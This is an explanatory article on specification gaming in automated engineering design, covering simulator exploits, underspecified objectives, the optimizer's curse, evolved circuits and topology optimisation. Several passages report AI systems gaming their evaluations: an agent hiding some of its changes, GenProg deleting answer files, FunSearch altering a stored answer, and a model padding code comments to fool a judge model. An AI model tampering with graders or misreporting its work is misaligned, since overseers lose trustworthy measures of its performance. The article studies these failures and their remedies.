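# Specification gaming and oversight in AI-driven engineering and generative design

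## How automated design works and how it can go wrong

Generative design is the use of software to produce candidate designs from stated goals and constraints. An engineer specifies what a part must do, how much it may weigh and which loads it must carry, and a program searches thousands of possible designs for one that meets these requirements well. Engineers have used the method to design brackets, wings, antennas and medical implants. Building every candidate would cost too much, so a simulator replaces physical tests until late in the process. The finished object therefore depends on how accurate the simulator is and how completely the engineer stated the goal, and a design can rank highest because of a flaw in either one.

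### The design loop

Almost every system of this kind repeats four steps. A search proposes a design, and a simulator predicts how it would behave. For a load-bearing part, the simulator usually uses finite element analysis, which divides the part into many small elements and computes the stress and deformation in each. For a wing, it uses computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which computes the flow of air around the shape. A program called the scoring function then turns the prediction into a numerical score, which the search uses to choose its next proposal.

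*Frontier-Eng* (2026), a set of 47 engineering tasks for testing AI systems, defines the design loop formally. Each task consists of background material, a starting design and an evaluator. For each design x, the evaluator returns a score s(x) and a value v(x), which is 1 if the design meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise. The system can submit a fixed number of designs, using all earlier results to choose each one, and aims for the highest s(x) among designs with v(x) = 1. This definition doesn't include the built object, so anything the engineer wants from that object has to be expressed in v or s.

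Search methods differ in how they produce the next design. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the best-scoring designs, varies them and repeats. Topology optimisation computes where to put material within a given volume so that a part performs best, usually at a fixed weight. It moves material step by step towards the places where it improves performance most.

Both methods need many simulations, which can be slow, so engineers often train a surrogate model, a fast model (often a neural network) that predicts the simulator's output. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests search methods on aircraft wings. An average CFD evaluation took about 30 processor-core hours, while the surrogate's estimate took about one second. The evolutionary algorithms could score 4,096 wings per run with the surrogate, but only 32 with CFD.

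The newest kind of search uses an agent, a language model that can run programs and read their output. The agent proposes designs by writing code or parameter files, and it can draw on general engineering knowledge and earlier scores. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), an agent had 14 simulations to improve a stent, and had to predict each design's results and give its reasons.

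### Specification gaming

All these methods raise the score that the engineer specified, which may differ from what the engineer wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the resulting failure as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

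Many papers call specification gaming "reward hacking", though some use that term more narrowly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, cite a formal definition under which pursuing the score must make the true result worse. The broader meaning is more useful for engineering, because a design that raises the score without any real improvement still uses up the simulation and testing budget.

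In automated design, specification gaming has three sources. They need different repairs, so it helps to keep them apart.

A simulator exploit is a design that scores well because the simulator gets the physics wrong. For example, *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that a language-model search for solar panel structures at first earned very high scores with tiers that floated in the air. The fix is to correct the simulator or rule out designs it simulates incorrectly.

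An objective is underspecified when its score or constraints leave out something the real object must do. The resulting design can then fail even if the simulator is perfectly accurate. If an engineer asks for the lightest bracket that carries a vertical load and lists no sideways load, the chosen bracket may snap when knocked sideways. In *Fidelity Regret*, Flynn (2026) measured a case of this in genetic circuits, which are sets of genes that make a cell compute a logical function. A simulator that needed little compute predicted each circuit's output signal but left out the burden on the host cell. In all ten combinations of gene library and circuit size examined, the circuit selected with this simulator burdened growth more than the best available one. Engineers can fix the objective by adding the missing requirement, but someone must first notice that it is missing.

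The remaining source is interference with the scoring program, for example by editing a test or writing a false result into a log. A language-model agent with access to files may be able to do this, though an evolutionary algorithm that only varies the dimensions of a wing ordinarily cannot. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, ran 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks and found an attempt to get the score without doing the work in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3%. One model altered the program that collected its changes to hide some of them. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because grading ran in a separate environment with a clean copy of the checking code.

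That rate is probably low, because it comes from tasks that Cole and colleagues had already attacked to find weak points. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built tasks that reward unintended actions. Every model they tested took such actions at non-negligible rates in most of their eight settings.

Locking the evaluator addresses interference but not the other two sources. *Frontier-Eng* marks its evaluators read-only and concludes that, in its battery-charging task, an agent cannot raise the score without improving the charging physics. That conclusion does not follow, because the battery simulator is a simplified model, and an agent could raise the score by exploiting the model's errors without changing its code.

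In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for AI systems in general, between flawed rewards, which researchers must rewrite, and loopholes in the training environment, which they must close. They call the boundary fuzzy, and it is fuzzy in engineering too, where a missing sideways load can count as a gap in either the objective or the simulated world.

Some designs disappoint for reasons other than specification gaming. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, note that a system with a well-specified objective can still fail for unrelated reasons, and a sound design can fail because of a bad weld. A simulator's results may be off by a few per cent for every design, but this is an exploit only if the error is why a particular design won.

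A strange solution is not necessarily specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped Lego block with Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts in 2016 and proved pivotal in the game. They place the two on one spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell such cases apart. Engineers have one advantage in that they can build the object and measure it, at least for the properties they think to measure.

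### Why search makes simulator error worse

A simulator can be right on average and still mislead a search. Suppose that every design performs at 100, and that the simulator's error follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around zero with a standard deviation of 5. A design picked at random scores 100 on average, but the top-scoring of 10 designs scores about 108 and the top-scoring of 1,000 about 116. Both still perform at 100, and they score highest only because the simulator overestimated them the most.

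In practice, designs also differ in true performance. If true performance varies around 100 with a standard deviation of 5, independently of the error, the highest-scoring of 1,000 designs scores about 123 but has a true performance of about 111. The search has found a better design, but half of the apparent gain is error, because true performance and error vary equally and so contribute equally to a high score.

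A rare bug might also add 50 points to the score of one design in 1,000. Ten random trials have about a 1% chance of including an affected design (1 − 0.999¹⁰), so an engineer who tries ten designs by hand will probably never discover the bug. With 1,000 trials, the chance is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). An affected design almost always wins, with a score near 150 but a true performance near 100, hardly better than a random pick.

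| Designs tried | Best score, all designs truly at 100 | Best score, true performance varies | True performance of that design | Chance of meeting the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 108 | 111 | 105 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 116 | 123 | 111 | 63% |

*The two "best score" columns leave the bug out.*

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the general effect and showed that it does not depend on the bell curve. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out the proof, which is short. Let A be the design with the highest score and B the design that is truly best.

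1. A's score minus A's true value is at least A's score minus B's true value, because B is truly at least as good as A.
2. A's score minus B's true value is at least B's score minus B's true value, because A has the higher score.
3. If the estimates are unbiased, B's score minus B's true value averages zero. The overestimate of A therefore averages zero or more.

The overestimate shrinks when the options' true values differ, since the best option is then easier to pick out, but it shrinks more slowly than the original paper indicated. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation of the error apart, Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction gives an average overestimate of 0.54 standard deviations, up from the 0.22 first printed.

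They propose lowering the winning score towards the value expected beforehand. In the example above, an engineer who knew both spreads would cut 123 to about 111. Ben-Haim asks how the engineer would know them. The question matters in the case of the rare bug, where the same rule would cut a score of 150 only to 125, although the design really performs at about 100.

The example assumes that designs arrive at random and that each has its own independent error, but real errors are often shared. If a simulator overrates every design by the same amount, all the scores are wrong but their order is right, and Smith and Winkler expect less disappointment when errors rise and fall together. In a directed search, however, shared errors can do harm. If an evolutionary algorithm finds a design that scores well because of a fault in the simulator, it will keep and vary that design, and many of the variants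 will benefit from the same fault. The 63% figure therefore can't predict the result of such a search, which might converge on designs far from the bug or move directly towards it.

A directed search also tends to leave the region where the simulator is reliable. Yang and colleagues note that their surrogate's errors vary most for wings unlike those in its training data, and optimisation pushes designs towards such wings. In one run, the surrogate's predicted lift-to-drag ratio rose by 2.9 from an agent's first wing to its second, while the CFD result rose by 1.1. Good average accuracy gives little protection against this problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model with a small average error whose recommended option is worth nothing.

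Flynn compared random and directed search using language models that proposed genetic circuits. He measured how far the selected circuit fell short on a better reference, on a scale from 0 for the best possible circuit to 1 for the worst. When the models received a fast simulator's score and revised their proposals, the shortfall grew from 0.60 after one round to 0.74 after five. When they drew several proposals without feedback and kept the top scorer, the shortfall fell from 0.90 to 0.78 for one model and stayed at about 0.88 for another. These shortfalls started higher and had less room to rise, which weakens the contrast. In a separate, more convincing control, Flynn judged one set of proposals and selections against two references. More search reduced the shortfall where the simulator and the reference ranked the same circuit highest, and increased it where they ranked different circuits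 highest.

The usual defence is to use part of the budget for more accurate simulations of the search's top-ranked designs. In Flynn's data, re-scoring the less accurate simulator's top designs with about a third of the budget cut the average excess shortfall from 0.305 to 0.016, though he chose that fraction using the same data. Yang and colleagues found that the outcome also depends on how the search uses the results. At the middle of their three loads, a method that used CFD results to change its later proposals ended with a usable wing in all ten runs, compared with four out of ten for a method that worked through a fixed list of the surrogate's top-ranked designs.

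### Verification, validation and the simulation-to-reality gap

Engineers verify a simulator by checking that it solves its equations correctly, and validate it by checking that those equations describe the real object. They can do much of the verification at a desk, for instance by repeating a calculation with a finer mesh of elements to see whether the result changes, but validation requires measurements. The difference between a design's simulated and measured performance is called the simulation-to-reality gap.

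*Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026), a study of power-electronics modules, reports both verification and validation checks. In verification, changing the mesh changed the computed stress in the ceramic by up to about 16% in some designs. In validation, the predicted warping differed from measured values by 15% to 34%. The optimisers also exploited the surrogate's errors at the edges of the permitted range. The designs they chose for the lowest ceramic stress were those whose stress the surrogate underestimated most, at first by about a quarter. Two rounds of new simulations in those regions removed most of the error for the best compromise designs.

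The study does not claim to have validated its optimised designs in hardware. This is a limitation because accurate predictions for ordinary designs are weak evidence about an optimised design that lies where the prediction errors are largest.

An underspecified objective can pass both checks. A simulator may solve the right equations correctly and predict a bracket's stiffness to within 1%, but the bracket may still rust because the objective didn't include corrosion resistance. Rudner and Toner write that crude exploits of simulator bugs usually become obvious before deployment, while subtler faults in the objective may appear only after long or wide use.

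More checking helps only if it uses information that the search has not already used. The agents that Cole and colleagues tested scored an average of 18 points lower, out of 100, on hidden test cases than on the cases they were given. In a follow-up on two tasks, one of which was designing concrete buildings, agents were given an extra hour and told to check every change against the given cases. They held back more of their changes than agents without that instruction, but scored no better on the hidden cases.

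## Evolved creatures and circuits

Many of the best-documented early cases of specification gaming come from evolutionary algorithms. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), Karl Sims used one to breed simulated animals for swimming, walking and jumping. His video of the results includes outtakes of unexpected cheating. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2020) explains how these cheats worked, along with many others that researchers reported first-hand.

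### Energy from numerical errors

Sims's physics simulator advanced time in small steps. It at first used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. The method worked well for ordinary motion, but its errors built up when something moved fast. Some of the evolved swimmers twitched small body parts very quickly, gained energy from the errors and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds.

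A weight bouncing on a spring without friction shows where such energy comes from. Let x be the weight's position, v its velocity, ω the rate at which it oscillates and h the length of a time step. Euler's method computes the next position and velocity as

x′ = x + hv and v′ = v − hω²x.

The weight's energy is proportional to v² + ω²x², and substituting the new values gives

v′² + ω²x′² = (1 + h²ω²)(v² + ω²x²).

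A real weight of this kind would keep the same energy, but the simulated one gains a fraction h²ω² of its energy at every step. If hω is 0.01, the gain is 0.01% per step. If the weight oscillates 30 times as fast, the gain is 9% per step, and the energy doubles in eight steps. Swimming creatures also lose energy to drag, so the figures would differ, but a search that rewards speed will favour rapid twitching for the same reason. Sims's published system used a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and adjusts the step size accordingly.

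Nick Cheney's team had a related problem with soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. The search produced robots with only a few cells. During a long time step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the floor before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

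The energy that the corrective force supplies depends heavily on the length of the simulator's time step. If the force acts like a spring, this energy grows with the square of the depth to which a cell sinks into the ground. A cell moving down at 1 metre per second can sink 1 millimetre in a one-millisecond step and 10 millimetres in a step ten times as long, in which case the force supplies 100 times as much energy. Cheney's team raised the minimum size of a robot, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its steps.

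In 1997, Robert Feldt found a simulator exploit while evolving software to control the brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier's deck. The score rewarded low mechanical stress. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious. They braked so hard that the force value was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress.

Fixing one such fault gives little assurance that the search won't exploit another. When William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

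### Towers that fall over

Sims's walking experiments went wrong even though the simulator handled the relevant physics correctly. The score was a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, rather than creatures with legs. A 10-metre tower that topples moves its centre of mass about 5 metres sideways, so it averages half a metre per second over the ten seconds without taking a step. A real tower would fall in much the same way, so comparing the simulator with measurements would not have exposed the problem, which was an underspecified objective. Sims solved this by letting each creature settle before measuring its movement.

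A repaired objective can still have a loophole. Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump, and first scored them by the maximum height of their centre of gravity. Most were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some runs produced tall towers that scored well by standing still. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Scores rose almost tenfold, but when he watched the creatures, he saw heavy heads on long poles that toppled head first and swung their feet into the air.

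The same kind of gap appears in optical design. Christian Gagné's team evolved a lens system that beat two earlier families of designs by a factor of two. Other researchers had considered those earlier designs probably optimal. The new system met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Lehman and colleagues attribute cases like this to knowledge that experts take for granted and so never include in the score.

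### Circuits evolved on real hardware

If every candidate is built and measured, there is no simulator to exploit. This can be practical for electronic circuits, because software can rewire a chip called a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) in a moment. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes the first circuit evolved directly on such a chip.

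The circuit had to tell apart two square waves, at 1 and 10 kilohertz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson gave the algorithm 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells, with no clock and no outside components. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the two waves repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, so the circuit had to distinguish periods at least 20,000 times longer than the delay of any one cell, which many people thought impossible.

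A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit. The algorithm kept a population of 50, loaded each in turn into the chip and played it ten half-second tones in random order. The score measured the difference between the circuit's average output voltages for the two frequencies. The measuring instrument responded slightly differently to the two waves, so a circuit that just copied its input to its output earned some points, and the search got stuck on such circuits. Thompson recalibrated the score to give them zero. After two to three weeks and about 4,100 generations, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

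To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson held cell outputs at constant values and kept each change that did not impair performance. This left 32 cells. Some of them had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. Holding one such cell constant severely impaired the circuit, although the output of the cell's logic was not connected to anything. Thompson suggests that these cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. A simulator that treated the cells as ideal logic gates would not have reproduced such effects.

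The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly across the range the chip had experienced during the experiment, which spanned about 10 °C and was centred on about 31 °C. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the two tones began to flicker. The circuit could measure time only by the physical properties of its own parts, which change with temperature.

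Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit exploited manufacturing peculiarities of its particular chip. This is plausible, but Thompson's evidence is indirect, because he reports no test on a second chip. He moved the final population to a different region of the same chip. The previously best circuit's score fell by about 7%, while another circuit came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations there, the population again contained a perfect circuit.

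A few years later, Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, from ten transistors. Engineers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, and he supplied none. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), give the score for signals above 60 hertz as

a + k (f_min / f_max) (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest frequencies measured, f_target the goal of 25 kilohertz and k a constant. The second term rewards a steady frequency close to the target. Layzell added the first term because random circuits almost never oscillate, and the search needed something to reward at the start. It meant that a circuit could also earn points by amplifying noise.

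Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal with an unstable frequency. These circuits were using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up radio waves from nearby computers, which they then amplified. The score was based on only 2 milliseconds of output, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio signal was steady enough over that time to pass. The weak signals measured 10 to 50 millivolts, while every real oscillator reached at least 100, so requiring a minimum signal strength would have separated the two groups. However, the search might then have produced circuits that amplified the radio signal enough to meet the minimum.

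The real oscillators had hidden dependencies too. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Some circuits stopped working when a person unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after being reloaded, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the software set the board's switches in the original order. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope as part of their wiring and failed without it.

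Hardware testing therefore removes simulator exploits, but a design can still depend on the conditions of the test. Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit that relied on one chip or one temperature would score badly. This is a sound remedy for conditions that an engineer thinks to vary, but it doesn't cover those that few engineers would have thought of, such as the soldering iron.

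### The same exploits in newer systems

In 2026 Dharna and colleagues published a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, with two authors in common. It covers 26 cases from the work of more than 100 researchers in several branches of AI. For 16 of them, the scientists involved gave new first-hand accounts. The rest come from interviews, blog posts and papers, and in some cases Dharna and colleagues asked the original researchers for details. Dharna and colleagues wanted behaviour that had surprised people who were studying something else, so they mostly left out tests staged to see whether a model will deceive or threaten someone.

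Several of the exploits had appeared in evolutionary algorithms years before. Faulty collision handling, which Cheney's robots used to move, also helped players in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. OpenAI trained these players by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a program's behaviour through trial and error to earn more reward. The seekers used ramps to climb over walls. The hiders learned to remove the ramps from the game by pushing them into a corner at an angle that forced them through the wall.

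Neural networks that imitate a simulator can be exploited in similar ways. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one to imitate the video game Doom, then used an evolutionary algorithm to train a player inside the imitation. The player found movements that kept the monsters from firing there but would fail in the real game. An engineer who optimises a wing against a surrogate model likewise risks getting a design that exploits the model's errors.

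Other cases involve gaps in the objective. In one, a reinforcement learning program controlled the magnets of a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma for fusion research. The program kept the plasma stable on the real machine, but partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put the structure under heavy mechanical strain. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again, so the team removed those coils from the program's control and successfully trained it without them. As with the lens, experts had not written down a limit that was obvious to them.

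Automated search systems have also long interfered with their own scoring. GenProg, an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty software, produced a program that deleted the files containing the correct answers. With those files missing, the test gave a perfect score to that program and to others in the population. Years later, Google DeepMind's FunSearch, in which a language model writes and revises programs, found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make the task easier.

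Language models can judge designs as well as write them, which makes them a new kind of evaluator. A system called ACES used one model to write programming puzzles and another to label the skills each puzzle required. Its goal was to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of ten skills. In a test that started from only three puzzles, the first model began to list impressive skills in comments at the top of its code, although the code was simple and unrelated to those skills. The second model copied those claims into its labels, and the archive filled with puzzles that looked varied. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code.

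Dharna and colleagues describe the first model as lying. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the archive rewarded any comment that changed a label, whether or not the model represented the comment as false. The fix is useful either way, so an engineer who asks a language model to judge a design should give it the geometry and the test results but withhold the designer's own description.

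A search can exploit an AI judge's errors even when its output includes no claims about its work. Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search, looked for prompts that would make a language model produce unsafe answers. A second model estimated how likely each answer was to be unsafe. Some evolved prompts were so unusual that this judge rated safe answers as unsafe, so the search's archive filled with ineffective prompts. The researchers switched to a judge that compared answers with one another, which was harder to fool.

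### Useful surprises

Both collections argue that the search behind these exploits also produces valuable new designs. FunSearch is good evidence for this. It altered the stored answer, but it also found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a high-dimensional grid without any three lying on a line. Its programs led to the largest improvement in 20 years in a related lower bound.

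Confirming that a surprising result is a discovery often requires a check that the search did not control. Babak Hodjat's evolutionary system produced a set of rules that seemed too small to route signals correctly. His team suspected a scoring error and tested the rules on every possible input, and the rules passed. Mario Krenn was similarly surprised by a program that designed optics experiments. He had given it two sources of entangled photon pairs (particles with linked properties), each able to produce three linked states, and he expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement. The program found a design with ten. After days of discussion with his supervisor, Krenn realised that the design used a real technique from the early 1990s that he had not known about, and the result led to a new line of research.

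People can disagree about which results count as exploits. In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm built a library of gaits for a six-legged robot, one for each combination of foot-contact times. The researchers thought walking with no foot contact was impossible, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues list this among valid solutions. Dharna and colleagues call it an exploit and compare it with a simulated humanoid that learned to slide on its hips through reinforcement learning. The gait is useful for getting a damaged robot to walk but not for studying normal walking.

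Engineers can get new ideas without accepting exploits. After Sims corrected his simulator, his creatures evolved many other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Correcting the evaluator like this removes only false rewards. Restricting which designs the search may try has a greater drawback, because it can also exclude good ones. Bird and Layzell note that conventional design rules would make their circuits easier to understand but would lose the possible benefits of unconventional design.

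### How common are exploits?

Neither collection shows how often exploits occur. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for a "greatest hits" collection. They don't know how many projects ran without an exploit, and they suggest a survey of researchers as future work. They still conclude that surprise is "common, rather than a rare exception", and Dharna and colleagues say much the same about creativity and mischief in AI agents. The number and variety of cases make it unlikely that exploits are confined to one method or one careless laboratory.

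The selection could make exploits look either more or less common than they are. Researchers remember and submit entertaining failures, which leads to overestimates. But they can only submit the exploits they noticed, and most of these were absurd, like the 20-metre lens. An exploit that added 3% to the predicted stiffness of a bracket might go unnoticed or unreported.

Retelling can also remove figures that readers need. Dharna and colleagues describe the evolved radio but omit that ten runs produced real oscillators. Even the original paper does not report how many runs produced a radio.

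For similar reasons, the collections can't show whether newer systems are more prone to exploits. Dharna and colleagues argue that large pretrained models "supercharge" the old failures. In one of their examples, a program playing the dungeon game NetHack had to find a character called the Oracle. Its rewards were based on a language model's assessment of progress, and it learned to eat a mould that caused hallucinations, which could make a nearby monster look like the Oracle and trigger the reward. Earlier programs had not found this trick, and the researchers suspected that the language model had made the search more powerful. That is a reasonable guess about one game, but to test the general claim, researchers would have to run different methods on the same tasks with equal budgets and inspect every winning design, including those that looked ordinary.

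## Topology optimisation of load-bearing parts

Topology optimisation calculates how the score would change if each small piece of a part held slightly more material, whereas an evolutionary algorithm varies designs at random. If the simulator gives a pattern too high a score, these calculations lead straight to it, and the same pattern appears in run after run. Researchers have studied several of these patterns since the 1990s, so their causes and the drawbacks of removing them are well known.

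### The density method

The engineer marks out a volume, sets the supports and loads, and states how much of the volume the material may fill. The program divides the volume into finite elements and determines which should be solid and which empty. It can't try every combination, because even 100 elements allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰, layouts (Sigmund, 1997, *On the Design of Compliant Mechanisms Using Topology Optimization*). The density method therefore gives each element a density ρ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid), so that the program can change the design gradually.

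The usual goal is to minimise compliance, the work done by the loads as the part gives way under them. If the vector f holds the loads and u the displacements they cause, the problem is to

minimise C = fᵀu, subject to K(ρ)u = f, Σρᵢvᵢ ≤ V* and 0 ≤ ρᵢ ≤ 1,

where K is the stiffness matrix of the whole part, vᵢ the volume of element i and V* the permitted volume of material. The program then works through a loop.

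1. It gives every element the same density, for example 0.3.
2. It solves K(ρ)u = f to find how the part deforms.
3. It computes how compliance would change with each density, ∂C/∂ρᵢ = −uᵀ(∂K/∂ρᵢ)u.
4. It moves material from elements where it helps least to elements where it helps most, keeping the total fixed.
5. It returns to step 2 until the densities stop changing.

One simulation supplies the slopes for all the elements at once, which is why the method can handle a million of them.

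Most engineers can't manufacture a half-dense element, so the method has to discourage them. It sets the stiffness of an element to

E = Emin + ρᵖ(E0 − Emin).

Here E0 is the stiffness of the solid material and p is a penalty, usually 3. Emin is a tiny stiffness that keeps the equations solvable where elements are empty; *A new generation 99 line Matlab code for compliance Topology Optimization* (2020) sets it to a billionth of E0. With p = 3, an element of density 0.5 has 0.5³ = 12.5% of the full stiffness but uses 50% of the material. If two side-by-side elements share a load and there is only enough material to fill one, spreading it evenly gives the pair 25% of the stiffness of one solid element, while filling one and leaving the other empty gives 100%. Half-dense elements therefore become "uneconomical", in Sigmund's word, and most of them disappear.

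When the penalty exponent p is 1, the compliance problem has a single best answer, though one with large grey regions of intermediate density. Raising p to 3 creates many local optima. Sigmund and Petersson (1998), in *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*, report that small changes to the settings can alter the "optimal" design drastically. Programs often raise p gradually to reduce this problem, but an optimised part is still only the best design found in one run.

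### Checkerboards and one-node hinges

Early programs often filled parts of a design with solid and empty elements alternating like the squares of a chessboard. Calculations reviewed by Sigmund and Petersson showed that the simulator overestimated the stiffness of this pattern. Some researchers had thought it was an optimal microstructure.

The simplest flat element is a square with a node at each corner, and neighbouring elements pass forces only through the nodes they share. Two solid squares that touch at one corner share a node, so the simulator transfers load between them, although real material would have no width at that point. The squares can also deform in only a few ways, so they can't reproduce the severe local distortion around such a corner, which makes the pattern seem even stiffer.

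A checkerboard is a simulator exploit, so one remedy is to improve the simulator by using elements with eight or nine nodes. These can deform in more ways, but they take much more computing time, and in the density method they prevent checkerboards only if the penalty p is low enough. In one example that Sigmund and Petersson cite, p had to stay below 2.29, while the usual value is 3. Many commercial programs automatically smooth the final picture. Sigmund and Petersson advise against this smoothing, which hides the checkerboard but leaves the false stiffness that produced it.

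Corner contacts cause a different problem in compliant mechanisms, which are one-piece devices, such as tiny grippers, that move by bending. If two stiff arms meet at a single node, one arm can rotate around it without bending any material. Rahmatalla and Swan (2005), in *Sparse monolithic compliant mechanisms using continuum structural topology optimization*, call these points "de facto hinges" and attribute them to both the finite element model and the way engineers pose the problem.

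The objective would cause trouble even with a perfect simulator, because it rewards a mechanism that moves easily at the output yet is stiff under load. Yin and Ananthasuresh (2003), in *Design of Distributed Compliant Mechanisms*, observe that a set of rigid bars joined by hinges best meets this objective. With a more accurate simulator, the optimiser would therefore tend to replace each one-node hinge with a very thin neck, when the engineer wanted a part that bends along its whole length. Reliable hinges are very hard to make at microscopic scale, which is where engineers most want compliant mechanisms.

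Rahmatalla and Swan instead changed the optimisation problem by attaching stiff artificial springs to the points where force enters and leaves the mechanism. As they made the springs stiffer, the material became more continuous, until the hinges disappeared. They then removed the springs and adjusted the amount of material until the mechanism moved as required.

### Designs that change with the mesh

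Rerunning a topology optimisation on a finer mesh, the usual check, can change the design itself. Sigmund and Petersson show a beam optimised with 600 elements and again with 5,400. The second version has a qualitatively different layout, with many more members, which are also thinner.

Much of mesh dependence comes from an underspecified objective rather than an error in the simulator. For a fixed volume of material, adding holes generally makes a design stiffer, so for any design there is usually a finer one that scores better. The problem therefore has no best answer, and the program stops at the finest detail that the mesh can represent. The score doesn't include the difficulty of making thin members.

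### Filters, projection and minimum sizes

A density filter deals with both checkerboards and mesh dependence. It replaces each element's density with a weighted average of the densities within a radius R, with weights proportional to 1 − d/R at distance d. Alternating solid and empty elements average to intermediate densities, which the penalty discourages. Details much smaller than R can't form, however fine the mesh.

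Density filters blur the edge of every member. Lazarov, Wang and Sigmund (2016), in *Length scale and manufacturability in density-based topology optimization*, measure this greyness on a scale from 0% for a design of only solid and empty elements to 100% for one that is half-dense throughout. An L-shaped bracket optimised with a density filter scored 20%. Someone must then decide where the real edges lie, and Lazarov, Wang and Sigmund warn that such editing can completely destroy the benefit of the optimisation.

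Projection sharpens the edges by pushing each filtered density ρ̃ towards 0 or 1:

ρ̄ = [tanh(βη) + tanh(β(ρ̃ − η))] / [tanh(βη) + tanh(β(1 − η))].

The threshold η is often 0.5, and β sets the sharpness. With β = 8, a density of 0.6 becomes 0.83 and a density of 0.4 becomes 0.17. Starting with a large β tends to trap the search in a poor design, so programs usually raise it in stages, which takes many more iterations.

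Projection also undoes some of the filter's protection. *On projection methods, convergence and robust formulations in topology optimization* (2011) shows that simple projection doesn't ensure that local details converge as the mesh becomes finer. Lazarov and colleagues designed a gripper in which hinges still formed between members. Their heat sink stayed 15% grey even with the most effective projection they tried, because intermediate densities improved its score.

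A more reliable method tests each design in three versions: as drawn, eroded (slightly too thin everywhere) and dilated (slightly too thick). The program then optimises the design for whichever version performs worst. A one-node hinge disappears in the eroded version, which disconnects the mechanism and gives it a poor score. The method ensures a minimum width for both members and gaps, provided that the three versions have the same layout.

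| L-shaped bracket | Compliance | Greyness |
|---|---|---|
| Density filter only | 201.5 | 20.1% |
| Filter and projection | 149.5 | 0.9% |
| Robust design, as drawn | 151.0 | 1.1% |
| Robust design, eroded | 182.8 | 1.8% |

*Lower compliance means a stiffer part. Figures from Lazarov and colleagues.*

The robust bracket is only about 1% more flexible than the one made with simple projection. Its eroded version is 21% more flexible than the version as drawn, so the engineer can see how much a manufacturing error could matter. The main drawback is computing time, because each version needs its own simulation. In 2016 Lazarov and colleagues named this, together with the many iterations, as the main reason industry had not adopted the method. They also found a shortcut for compliance. Because the eroded version is always the most flexible and the dilated version always uses the most material,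 the program can simulate only the eroded version while limiting the volume of the dilated one. This takes one simulation per step, as in the standard method.

### Stress limits

A part can have low compliance and still crack at a sharp corner, so an engineer may ask for the lightest part that keeps stress below a limit. *Lightweight Structure Design Under Force Location Uncertainty* (2018) notes that the best solution to this problem is an empty volume, which weighs nothing and contains no overstressed material. It therefore requires a solid outer shell that has to carry the load, and the program adds material inside to relieve the shell. *Stress-constrained topology optimization of lattice-like structures using component-wise reduced order models* (2022) finds the same empty solution in its formulation but reports that the search doesn't reach it in practice.

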